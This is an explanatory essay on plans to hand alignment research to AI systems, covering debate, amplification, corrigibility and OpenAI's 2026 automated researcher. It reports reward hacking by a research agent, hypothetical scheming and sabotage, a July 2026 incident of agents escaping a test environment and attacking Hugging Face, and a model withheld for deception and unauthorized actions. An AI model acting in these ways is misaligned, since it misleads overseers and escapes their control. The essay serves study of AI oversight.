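# Plans to hand alignment research to AI systems

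## What it means to hand alignment research to AI

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Several AI developers and independent researchers now want AI systems to do a growing share, and eventually almost all of it. In one early experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave a team of AI agents a small language model that lies when someone pressures it. The agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that stops the lying. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one processor and received a score.

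### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or writing and running code, and use the results to choose its next step without a person giving each instruction. An agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. The AARs in the deception experiment ran on Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, and their method was post-training. After a language model has learned to predict huge amounts of text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions, answer helpfully and, ideally, not lie. The score came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for marking the answers.

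In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles and acts reasonably even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. A model that lies because its instructions encourage lying may have good goal alignment but poor value alignment. When Pachocki writes about alignment in the long run, he means value alignment, because nobody can train a model in advance on every situation it will meet.

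An AI researcher can reward hack, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent whose job was to get a strong model to learn math from a weaker model's answers. The agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the weaker model and had the strong model pick the most common answer every time.

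Scheming is worse than reward hacking. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and notes that a model may sometimes reward-hack without scheming. In the deception project, an agent would be reward hacking if it built its training data to imitate the benchmark, and scheming if it deliberately left its successor with a hidden tendency to lie because it wanted an ally. A second benchmark that the agent has never seen has a decent chance of exposing the imitation, but it may not expose the scheming, because a schemer would want to pass that test too.

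### From assistance to handoff

AI can take over research in pieces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of OpenAI's own researchers using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and data, running the experiment, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

Suppose a person wants to make the lying model honest. At the assistance stage, the person picks the problem, has an idea for some training data, and asks an AI to write the training script and fix it when it crashes. The AI builds the experiment and perhaps runs some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of the company's own work, dates this stage to roughly 2023 to 2025, when staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot. Most mistakes at this stage are ordinary ones, such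 as a script that fails or numbers that look odd, and the person who had the idea is there to notice them.

Automation begins when the AI also chooses the experiments. The deception project had reached this stage. People decided what was worth fixing when they picked deception as the target, chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The agents then read the literature, proposed a method, coded it, trained the model, looked at the score and chose what to try next. People still have to judge whether a better deception score means a more honest model, because no benchmark can establish its own validity. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three automated research runs at the organization Arcadia Impact, warns that the metric an agent is optimizing often fails to capture the intent of the task.

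By the companies' own figures, most of their work had not gone past this point by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they still needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

Bowkis and colleagues sketch a possible later stage of automation, in which agents would invent new metrics and new lines of research. The agents would also increasingly write the overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming. In the deception project, an agent might conclude that the existing benchmarks test for the wrong thing, develop its own account of honesty, build a test for it, and report that the next model passes. People would read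 the report, and Bowkis and colleagues compare their role to that of a funding body reviewing the work its grant paid for.

Handoff is the point at which AI takes over virtually all safety research and the strategic decisions around it. For example, the AI, rather than a person, would decide whether deception is a priority, how much computing power to devote to it, when a problem counts as fixed, and whether the next model is safe to build. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines handoff as the point where people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. He distinguishes this from automation, because research could be fully automated while people still read along and stepped in only when they spotted a problem.

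Deference means letting AI do work or make decisions that people cannot effectively check. A laboratory could drift into deference without announcing any change. A team that keeps approving reports it can no longer follow has deferred, even if its procedures require human review.

### The argument for doing it

Alignment researchers are scarce. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner put their number at about 300 worldwide, compared with about 300 times as many people working to make AI more capable. That count is old, but researchers still report a shortage. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, and that each hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer ones where human judgment matters most.

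Meanwhile, AI is speeding up capability research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their value. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was a fourfold gain in output. The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Carlsmith's central fear is that fast, plentiful AI labor will drive capability research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor. Without a serious slowdown, humans would then run out of time to do the safety research.

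The remaining premise concerns people's ability to judge AI work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes OpenAI's alignment leads, who wrote in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us." Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for anyone to understand. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI look for mistakes in the first one's code, or by breaking a large question into pieces small enough for a person to check. Developing those methods adds to the alignment research that the same few hundred or few thousand people have to do.

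The shortage of researchers and the speed of capability work are good reasons to use AI labor as soon as it is useful. The limit on human judgment is a reason both for and against relying on AI. If people will not be able to evaluate what advanced AI does, they will need help, but they will also have trouble evaluating that help.

The argument also has a gap. It shows that AI could do a great deal of alignment research, but not that anyone will use it for that. An agent that can train deception out of a model can also help make the next model smarter, and companies today assign most of their human researchers to making models smarter. A company that gave alignment the same small share of its AI labor would speed up both kinds of work. Whether safety kept pace would then depend on which problem gets harder faster, which nobody knows.

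### The circularity worry

To rely on an AI's alignment research, people need reason to believe that the AI is not misleading them. For a highly capable AI, alignment research is supposed to supply that reason. If people already had it, much of the work would be done, but without it, the research comes from an AI they have no reason to trust.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book on the dangers of superintelligence that an AI able to solve the hard version of the alignment problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy." Joshua Clymer quotes the passage in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. On this view, no AI would be both trustworthy and capable enough to help.

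Defenders of automation think an AI could help with alignment research without being superintelligent. In a 2022 post, Jan Leike proposed building an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI that is aligned enough, and good enough at research, to help align more capable ones. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try more things in parallel, and people could check its ideas, since judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build this less capable AI, so aiming for it first is at least no harder.

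The deception project shows a way to break the circle. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, and the experimenters then tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These checks replaced much of the trust that the experimenters would otherwise have had to place in the agents, so nobody had to settle what the agents' real goals were.

That answer depends on how good the checks are. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leike's post objected that selecting the research that looks best to a human reviewer also selects for research that misleads the reviewer. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming, whenever wrong research can look right. The two sides are, to a fair extent, thinking of different research. Leike's claim is plausible for a training method that anyone can rerun and test. It is much less plausible for a fuzzy task, such as deciding whether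 forty experiments together show that a model is safe, where there are no clear evaluation criteria and experts may disagree about what counts as good work.

The worry therefore applies only to plans that depend on work people cannot check and need done before they have an AI worth trusting. Carlsmith recognizes that if building an alignment MVP took conceptual advances too large for humans alone, then "on pain of circularity" the help would have to come from something other than an alignment MVP. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it won't take such advances, and that a great deal of ordinary experimental work will be enough. That is a guess about how hard the problem is, and if it is wrong, the plan could be circular.

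### Four questions for any plan

AI needs to become capable enough to help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to also be capable of top-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have useful systems for at least some period beforehand. That period could be short. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. AI's ability is also uneven across the phases of research, and it may be ready to run experiments well before it is ready to choose them. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on a detour and asked its models what they would have done. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's actual next move 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments,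 where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

How far people must trust an AI agent that does alignment research depends on what they rely on it for. If it develops a training method that will face an independent test, they don't need to trust it very far, provided it cannot tamper with the test or get out of its workspace. They need to trust it much more if they rely on its verdict that the next model is safe. Plans that end in handoff need explicit criteria for that kind of trust, while plans that stop earlier can get by with less.

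The usual plan for getting from weaker systems to safe stronger ones is bootstrapping, which means using each generation of AI to help align the next, more capable one. In the version by Bowkis and colleagues, Agent N helps produce the evidence for an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Clymer finds the small steps reassuring because no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. But small steps also mean that more of them are needed. If each step had a 5 percent chance of an unnoticed failure, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten steps would be about 40 percent. The first agent must also not be scheming, and people have to establish that without an earlier vetted agent to help. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science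 Blog, the first systems to take on important alignment projects by themselves are the ones whose own alignment matters most, because everything after them gets easier if they are aligned.

People might still set goals, design the tests, read the results, or merely hold the power to stop the research. Each of these roles takes time and understanding, and both may run short. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck. Pachocki thinks the hard part of automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process." Someone who can halt the research but can no longer follow it is still part of the process in some sense, but it is hard to see how they would know when to halt it.

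## Proposals made before 2023

The technical ideas behind the current plans predate any AI that could have carried them out. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. None was a plan for automating alignment research, but the plans that appeared in 2022 relied on these methods because research easily becomes too hard for people to judge.

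### Iterated amplification

A person can train an AI by demonstrating a task or by grading the AI's attempts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) asked what to do when a task is too complex for a person to demonstrate or grade. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People's judgments of such designs may be far off, and an AI that learned from the results of real systems would have to wait ten years for each new piece of data.

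One proposal gives a person AI assistants. The person splits a question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current AI, and combines the answers. As long as this team does better than a single copy, the AI can improve by learning to predict the team's answers. The person then works with copies of the improved AI, and the cycle repeats.

For the transit question, training would start with the AI answering at random, so the person effectively works alone and can answer only easy questions, such as what a similar rail line cost to build. The AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then estimate what the new line will cost to build by having one copy of the AI look up similar projects and another work out how this one differs. The AI trains on the question and the finished answer, and learns to estimate construction costs in one step. Next, the person combines construction,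 maintenance and disruption into a total cost, and the AI learns to do that too. Eventually the person asks which design is better, has copies compare the costs, usefulness and risks, and weighs their answers. This involves value judgments, such as how much disruption a faster commute is worth, which the AI is supposed to learn along the way.

No one has to judge a whole transit system without help. If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce about 59,000 small questions at the bottom. The hope is that the trained AI answers the top question about as well as a team of people large enough to work through all of them.

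Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five puzzles whose answers a computer can calculate. In one, the AI was given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item lands after many shuffles. To find where an item lands after 40 shuffles, one can find where it lands after 20, then where an item starting from that position lands after 20 more. The AI learned all five puzzles almost as fast as an AI trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to an expert who could split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

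The "expert", however, was a short program, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The team of person and AI copies was also slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the AI was on questions one level down, because a deep answer needs several shallower answers to be right. Nobody knows how fast this loss would grow on less clear-cut questions than these puzzles, such as one about transit or about whether a model is honest. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) pairs amplification with a check in which the team also inspects the AI as it changes during training.

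### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting two AIs against each other. Both AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each AI is trained to win. In their example, someone wants to know where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If both debaters are good, the judge doesn't need to have thought of passports beforehand.

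The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and the judge can trust the outcome without following every consideration behind it. The claim holds in a mathematical example. Suppose Alice announces how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too. Bob points to the half with the false count, Alice splits it again, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

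Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they take, has a general version of this result. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to get that far.

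"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar each declared a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, or 74.4 percent if the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Honesty had an advantage in this game, but neither player could fake a pixel, whereas people arguing about research have no guarantee that the evidence is real.

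People are also worse judges than the theory assumes. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already thinks, and the concern persists in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Another weakness was easier to fix. The original scheme could require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed this out and designed new rules under which the honest side wins with a manageable amount, even against a liar who uses exponentially more.

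### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modeling, in which the developer trains a model to predict what the user will approve of, then trains an agent by trial and error to score well with that model. Nobody has to write down a formula for good behavior, but the method works only as far as the user can tell good behavior from bad.

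The recursive version uses agents trained this way to help the user evaluate the next agent. Suppose the next agent will write papers on whether a model is honest, and a human reader might not notice when a paper is flawed. The developer could first train one helper to rerun the code, another to check the statistics and a third to find conflicting earlier results, since a person can grade each of these narrower jobs. The user then grades the papers using the helpers' reports. Once the paper-writing agent performs well, it can help evaluate an agent with a harder task.

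A helper model's blind spots carry over to the agents it helps train. If the statistics helper always misses a certain kind of mistake, training will reward the paper-writing agent for making it. Debate partly protects against this because the opposing model is rewarded for finding the mistake. In amplification, independent copies of a model answer the smaller questions, and none is rewarded for finding errors in another's answer.

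### The basin of corrigibility

Paul Christiano argued in a 2017 post, *Corrigibility*, that small errors might not be fatal if the AI helps to correct them. A corrigible AI, in his broad sense, helps people find and fix its flaws, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control.

An ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so if those are slightly wrong, the error persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows the overseer would want that rough understanding improved. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction": an AI that starts anywhere near it should move further in. If that is right, a long chain of AIs aligning their successors is much less fragile than it looks, because later AIs can repair earlier errors. The later "Basin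 of Good Deference" applies a similar idea to handoff.

Christiano warned that if an AI accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values and finds deference useful, a slight difference in values turns it into an adversary. He instead wanted an AI that switches off because its overseer currently prefers that it do so. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weaker than humans might behave very differently when it reconsiders the principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons rather than being a principle it reconsiders, but granted that corrigibility learned in training can't protect against failures of the training itself.

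Critics have since added that nobody can measure corrigibility. Training can punish an AI for resisting shutdown, but it can't directly detect the motive behind an action, which the argument relies on. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a more recent proposal, tries to build corrigibility into the AI's goal. It rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected updates, so the AI gains nothing by actually rejecting them. This has worked in simple grid worlds and in language models given such goals in their prompts. Those settings are much simpler than that of a research agent that improves its successors, and even if Christiano's basin exists, we still don't know how to get an AI into it.

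### Leike's case for a minimal system

By 2022 language models could write code and passable prose, and Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, thought they could soon help with alignment research. In an essay, he proposed an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), a term Carlsmith later adopted, as a way around the shortage of alignment researchers. He argued that an AI system able to do this research would let an organization turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress.

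Because the system in Leike's proposal only does alignment research, it doesn't need to act in the physical world or use the open internet. It also doesn't need to tell people everything it knows, as long as it sometimes tells them something helpful. People don't need fundamentally new ideas about alignment before they build it. If they can recognize a good proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust, human feedback and recursive reward modeling might be enough to train the system.

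Leike invited readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, or the best of a million. Picking the best idea relies on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. As a fallback, Leike argued that if people can't tell good proposals from bad ones, human researchers' proposals face the same problem, since nobody could show that they deserve to be adopted. I think this argument is too hasty.

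A bad proposal from a human researcher is usually an honest mistake, but choosing the best-looking of a million AI proposals selects for one that looks good, whether or not it is good.

Leike admitted that an alignment MVP could well speed up AI research in general too, but he expected machine learning research to become automated anyway, so the MVP might not change the overall pace. Even if he was right, this would not give alignment research a head start over the rest of AI research.

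OpenAI adopted this approach as company strategy in August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI aligned enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. OpenAI planned to push existing alignment ideas as far as they would go and document where they failed. It expected its human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing AI research, and eventually to hand almost all of the intellectual labor to AI.

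The same year, Holden Karnofsky approached the problem through "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that has good reason to think it can build such an AI within a year, by training it with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Magma has between six months and two years to work with. It can't wait for a new theory of alignment, so it has to rely on existing methods and whatever help its own AI can give.

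### Objections and replies in 2022

People meant at least three things by "automating alignment research". AI might help human researchers work faster by summarizing papers or completing code. It might make original contributions, such as a new insight or a whole alignment proposal. Or it might build an aligned successor, doing all the necessary research. In 2022, AI could do only some of the summarizing and coding. The agents in the 2026 deception project made modest original contributions.

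According to an interviewer's summary from that year, Nate Soares objected to using AI for anything beyond speeding up paperwork. He argued that the hard part of alignment is understanding how to control minds, and that an AI that understands this can do many dangerous things with it, just as an AI that learns to drive blue cars can also drive red ones. Evan Hubinger suggested that a language model that only predicts text might write alignment research safely because it isn't pursuing a goal, if people could be sure that predicting text was all it did. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that such a model, if asked for an alignment post from 2040, may correctly predict that an unaligned AI will be faking the posts by then. Hubinger's idea also fits today's AARs poorly, since developers train agents to complete tasks and not just to predict text.

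Ethan Perez thought it unclear whether useful research ability or deception would come first. Richard Ngo saw the idea more as a description of what would happen by default than as a plan. He thought the open question was which alignment methods would best prepare the AIs that end up doing the work.

The longest argument in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment* was about whether evaluating research is easier than producing it. One commenter used a numerical example to support the objection that selecting for convincing research also selects for misleading research. In the example, 2^200 possible texts would look like promising proposals to a reviewer, but only 2^100 of them would work. A convincing text picked at random would then have about a one in 10^30 chance of working, and picking even more convincing texts wouldn't help.

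A defender of Leike pointed out that the same count applies to texts by humans, yet what humans write is not almost all persuasive nonsense. The critic answered that people can observe their own thinking and so trust the process as well as the result, whereas an AI might find it easier to fake a human-sounding line of reasoning than to follow one. They found that their main disagreement was over whether better reviewing makes evaluation easier than generation long before the reviewing is perfect. The defender thought it does, especially when informed critics have time to look for flaws.

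Cryptography came up as a test of whether evaluating proposals is easier than generating them. Recognizing a good cipher is surely easier than inventing one. But another skeptic guessed that designing AES, a standard cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher good, and there is still no proof that AES is secure. Alignment research is at an earlier stage than cryptography. Leike doubted that people alone could reliably reject every bad proposal. He hoped that people with AI assistance would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, which depends on debate, recursive reward modeling and similar methods.

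Wentworth's best-known objection, *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), borrows a comic passage about engineers who want unreliable software to correct unreliable hardware. The passage compares this to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla, which would still leave Tokyo damaged. Wentworth was mainly objecting to plans in which one AI saves people from another, and argued that people should start out strongly suspicious of such plans, however clever the details.

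A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* replied that software corrects hardware errors all the time, and that their own company's products do it pretty well. That is true, but a failing disk isn't trying to get past the error check. A better reply was that a sensible plan would start with a Tokyo policeman rather than Godzilla. The policeman is about as strong as other people, and they can understand him. He helps train a slightly stronger policeman who still does what the first one wants, and the process repeats. Eventually, one of them may have to report that the next recruit would be a Godzilla and that nobody knows how to prevent it. The plan then depends on the AI system in that position noticing the danger in time, and on people being willing to stop building stronger ones.

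## OpenAI: building a human-level automated alignment researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI turned Leike's idea of a minimal system into a research program. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The humans' main task was to get this first researcher right. Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the next step would be to ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

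### The three components

The first component was a training method that still works when people can't grade the output. One part of this was scalable oversight, through methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling. The other was generalization, or how a model behaves on tasks unlike those it trained on. For example, people might reward a model for reporting small experiments honestly, then need to know whether it will be just as honest about an experiment too large for them to follow.

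The second component was validation, which meant checking that the trained researcher is aligned. The team wanted to automate the search for bad behavior, which it called robustness. For example, one AI might write thousands of situations in which the researcher would gain by lying about a result, and flag those in which it lies. The team also wanted to automate interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to look for signs of misalignment. Interpretability could be the only way to catch an AI that pretends to be aligned and passes every test.

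The third component was a test of the first two. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them. For instance, it could train an automated researcher to sabotage one experiment in ten, then examine it without using that knowledge. If the methods missed the sabotage, finding no problems in the real automated researcher would be little evidence that it was aligned. Detecting the sabotage would be weaker evidence about the methods than missing it, because a flaw that people plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself during training.

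### What the deadline assumed

The team's four-year deadline fell in mid-2027. Leike and Sutskever believed superintelligence could arrive before 2030, though they were very unsure of the timing and said they had deliberately chosen the harder target. They also assumed that aligning it is "fundamentally a machine learning problem". On that view, good engineers with no background in alignment could contribute a great deal, and lessons from experiments on 2023 models would apply to much smarter ones. If alignment instead needs a new theory, more engineers and computing power might not produce it on schedule.

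In a footnote, OpenAI named two further assumptions that could fail. Models might stop generalizing well once deployed, or they might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The second failure would be especially bad for this plan because the first automated researcher would itself be trained under supervision. To succeed by their own standard, Leike and Sutskever would also have to convince the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved, which would take more than a model that merely seemed to behave well.

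### Weak-to-strong generalization

In the team's best-known study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked what happens when people supervise a model smarter than they are. No such model existed, so they had a small model supervise a large one. Training a stronger model on labels or judgments from a weaker one is called weak-to-strong supervision.

The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The large model might learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes, but it has already learned a lot about language and the world, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do.

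Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the strong ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose a small model can tell honest statements from lies 70 percent of the time, and the large model reaches 90 percent when trained on correct labels and 85 percent when trained on the small model's labels. The PGR is (85 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 75 percent. A PGR of 0 percent means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

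A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. If the supervisor scores 50 percent and the ceiling is 98 percent, a student with a PGR of 75 percent is wrong about one time in seven. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, so nobody can calculate it for the tasks that motivate the research, where people don't know the answers.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. There were three kinds of task:

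- On 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students usually beat their supervisors. They recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, the smallest supervisors gave a PGR near zero. It could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size, but with a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.
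- On data from ChatGPT, where the model had to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, the PGR was usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20.

Some changes to the training helped, but none worked on all three kinds of task. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. On chess, they improved results with a small-scale version of bootstrapping, a chain of models in which each one supervised a slightly larger one.

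The weakest result came on the task closest to how companies actually train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also gave two reasons their experiment may have been too easy. A future model may be very good at imitating human mistakes because it has read so much human writing, whereas the students had no such practice at imitating a small model's mistakes. The students had also probably seen people doing similar tasks in their pretraining text, which may not be true of superhuman abilities. In addition, none of the students had a reason to hide what it knew, as a scheming model would. The paper was a proof of concept. The problem turned out to suit automation because it had a clear score, and in 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to work on it.

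### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, but kept the goal of building an automated researcher. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes an October 2025 livestream in which chief executive Sam Altman called it plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

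OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, but its new target is an AI researcher of any kind, which, it wrote in September 2026, "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." The system could also work on capabilities, and OpenAI's timetable doesn't specify how the system's time will be divided. The schedule has also slipped. Leike and Sutskever wanted to solve the whole alignment problem by mid-2027, but the system that is now supposed to help solve it is due about eight months later.

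Pachocki justifies not separating alignment research from capabilities research by saying that most concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress on AI in general. He points out that human feedback was key to training the early assistants, and that advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's written reasoning. That is a fair reading of the history, but it also means that OpenAI's alignment successes have tended to arrive together with more capable models. An automated researcher that continues this pattern won't put alignment ahead of capabilities.

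OpenAI has also changed how much it wants to automate. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the system planned for 2028 as a team of agents able to handle problems too large or complex for humans. By June, Altman and Pachocki were instead describing a "tandem" of people and machines and calling full automation dangerous, according to tokenfeed's *openai discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*. In OpenAI's September account, the automated researcher works under human supervision.

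OpenAI says it met the September 2026 target by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that takes direction from people and handles clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents could now fix many of those experiments.

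These figures are stronger evidence of heavy use than of good research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays as research output, but they measure how long agents ran. An agent that spends all day on a hopeless experiment adds a full workday. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, though people still often had to step in on the longer ones. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so the company can reasonably say it has its intern. The published figures don't separate alignment work from other work, so they can't show whether the intern has done much for alignment.

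### The summer pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August while OpenAI gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

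The shutdown and the pause sharply cut the computing power used for reinforcement learning. On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities, but this reduced the total much less. OpenAI found that in the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models in the training it tracked fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI expects computing power freed up by safety rules to go to other research, which may not be about safety. However, it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure systems.

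On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

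Safety results can therefore change a release at OpenAI, even for a flagship model a few weeks before launch, though it is less clear how much they can change. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company judged the model against its own standard. It has shown that it will give up a launch and wait several weeks for a better model, but not that it would wait a year while competitors moved ahead.

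The case also complicates the plan to automate research. Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. An automated researcher needs persistence, because an agent that stops every hour to ask for permission is safer but can't do much research on its own.

An automated researcher works inside the company, so a model withheld from customers could still do alignment research. Jain said development had to be safe both inside the company and when models reach users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly treats internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring, as a separate stage between sandboxed research and public release.

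### Timing, trust and the role of people

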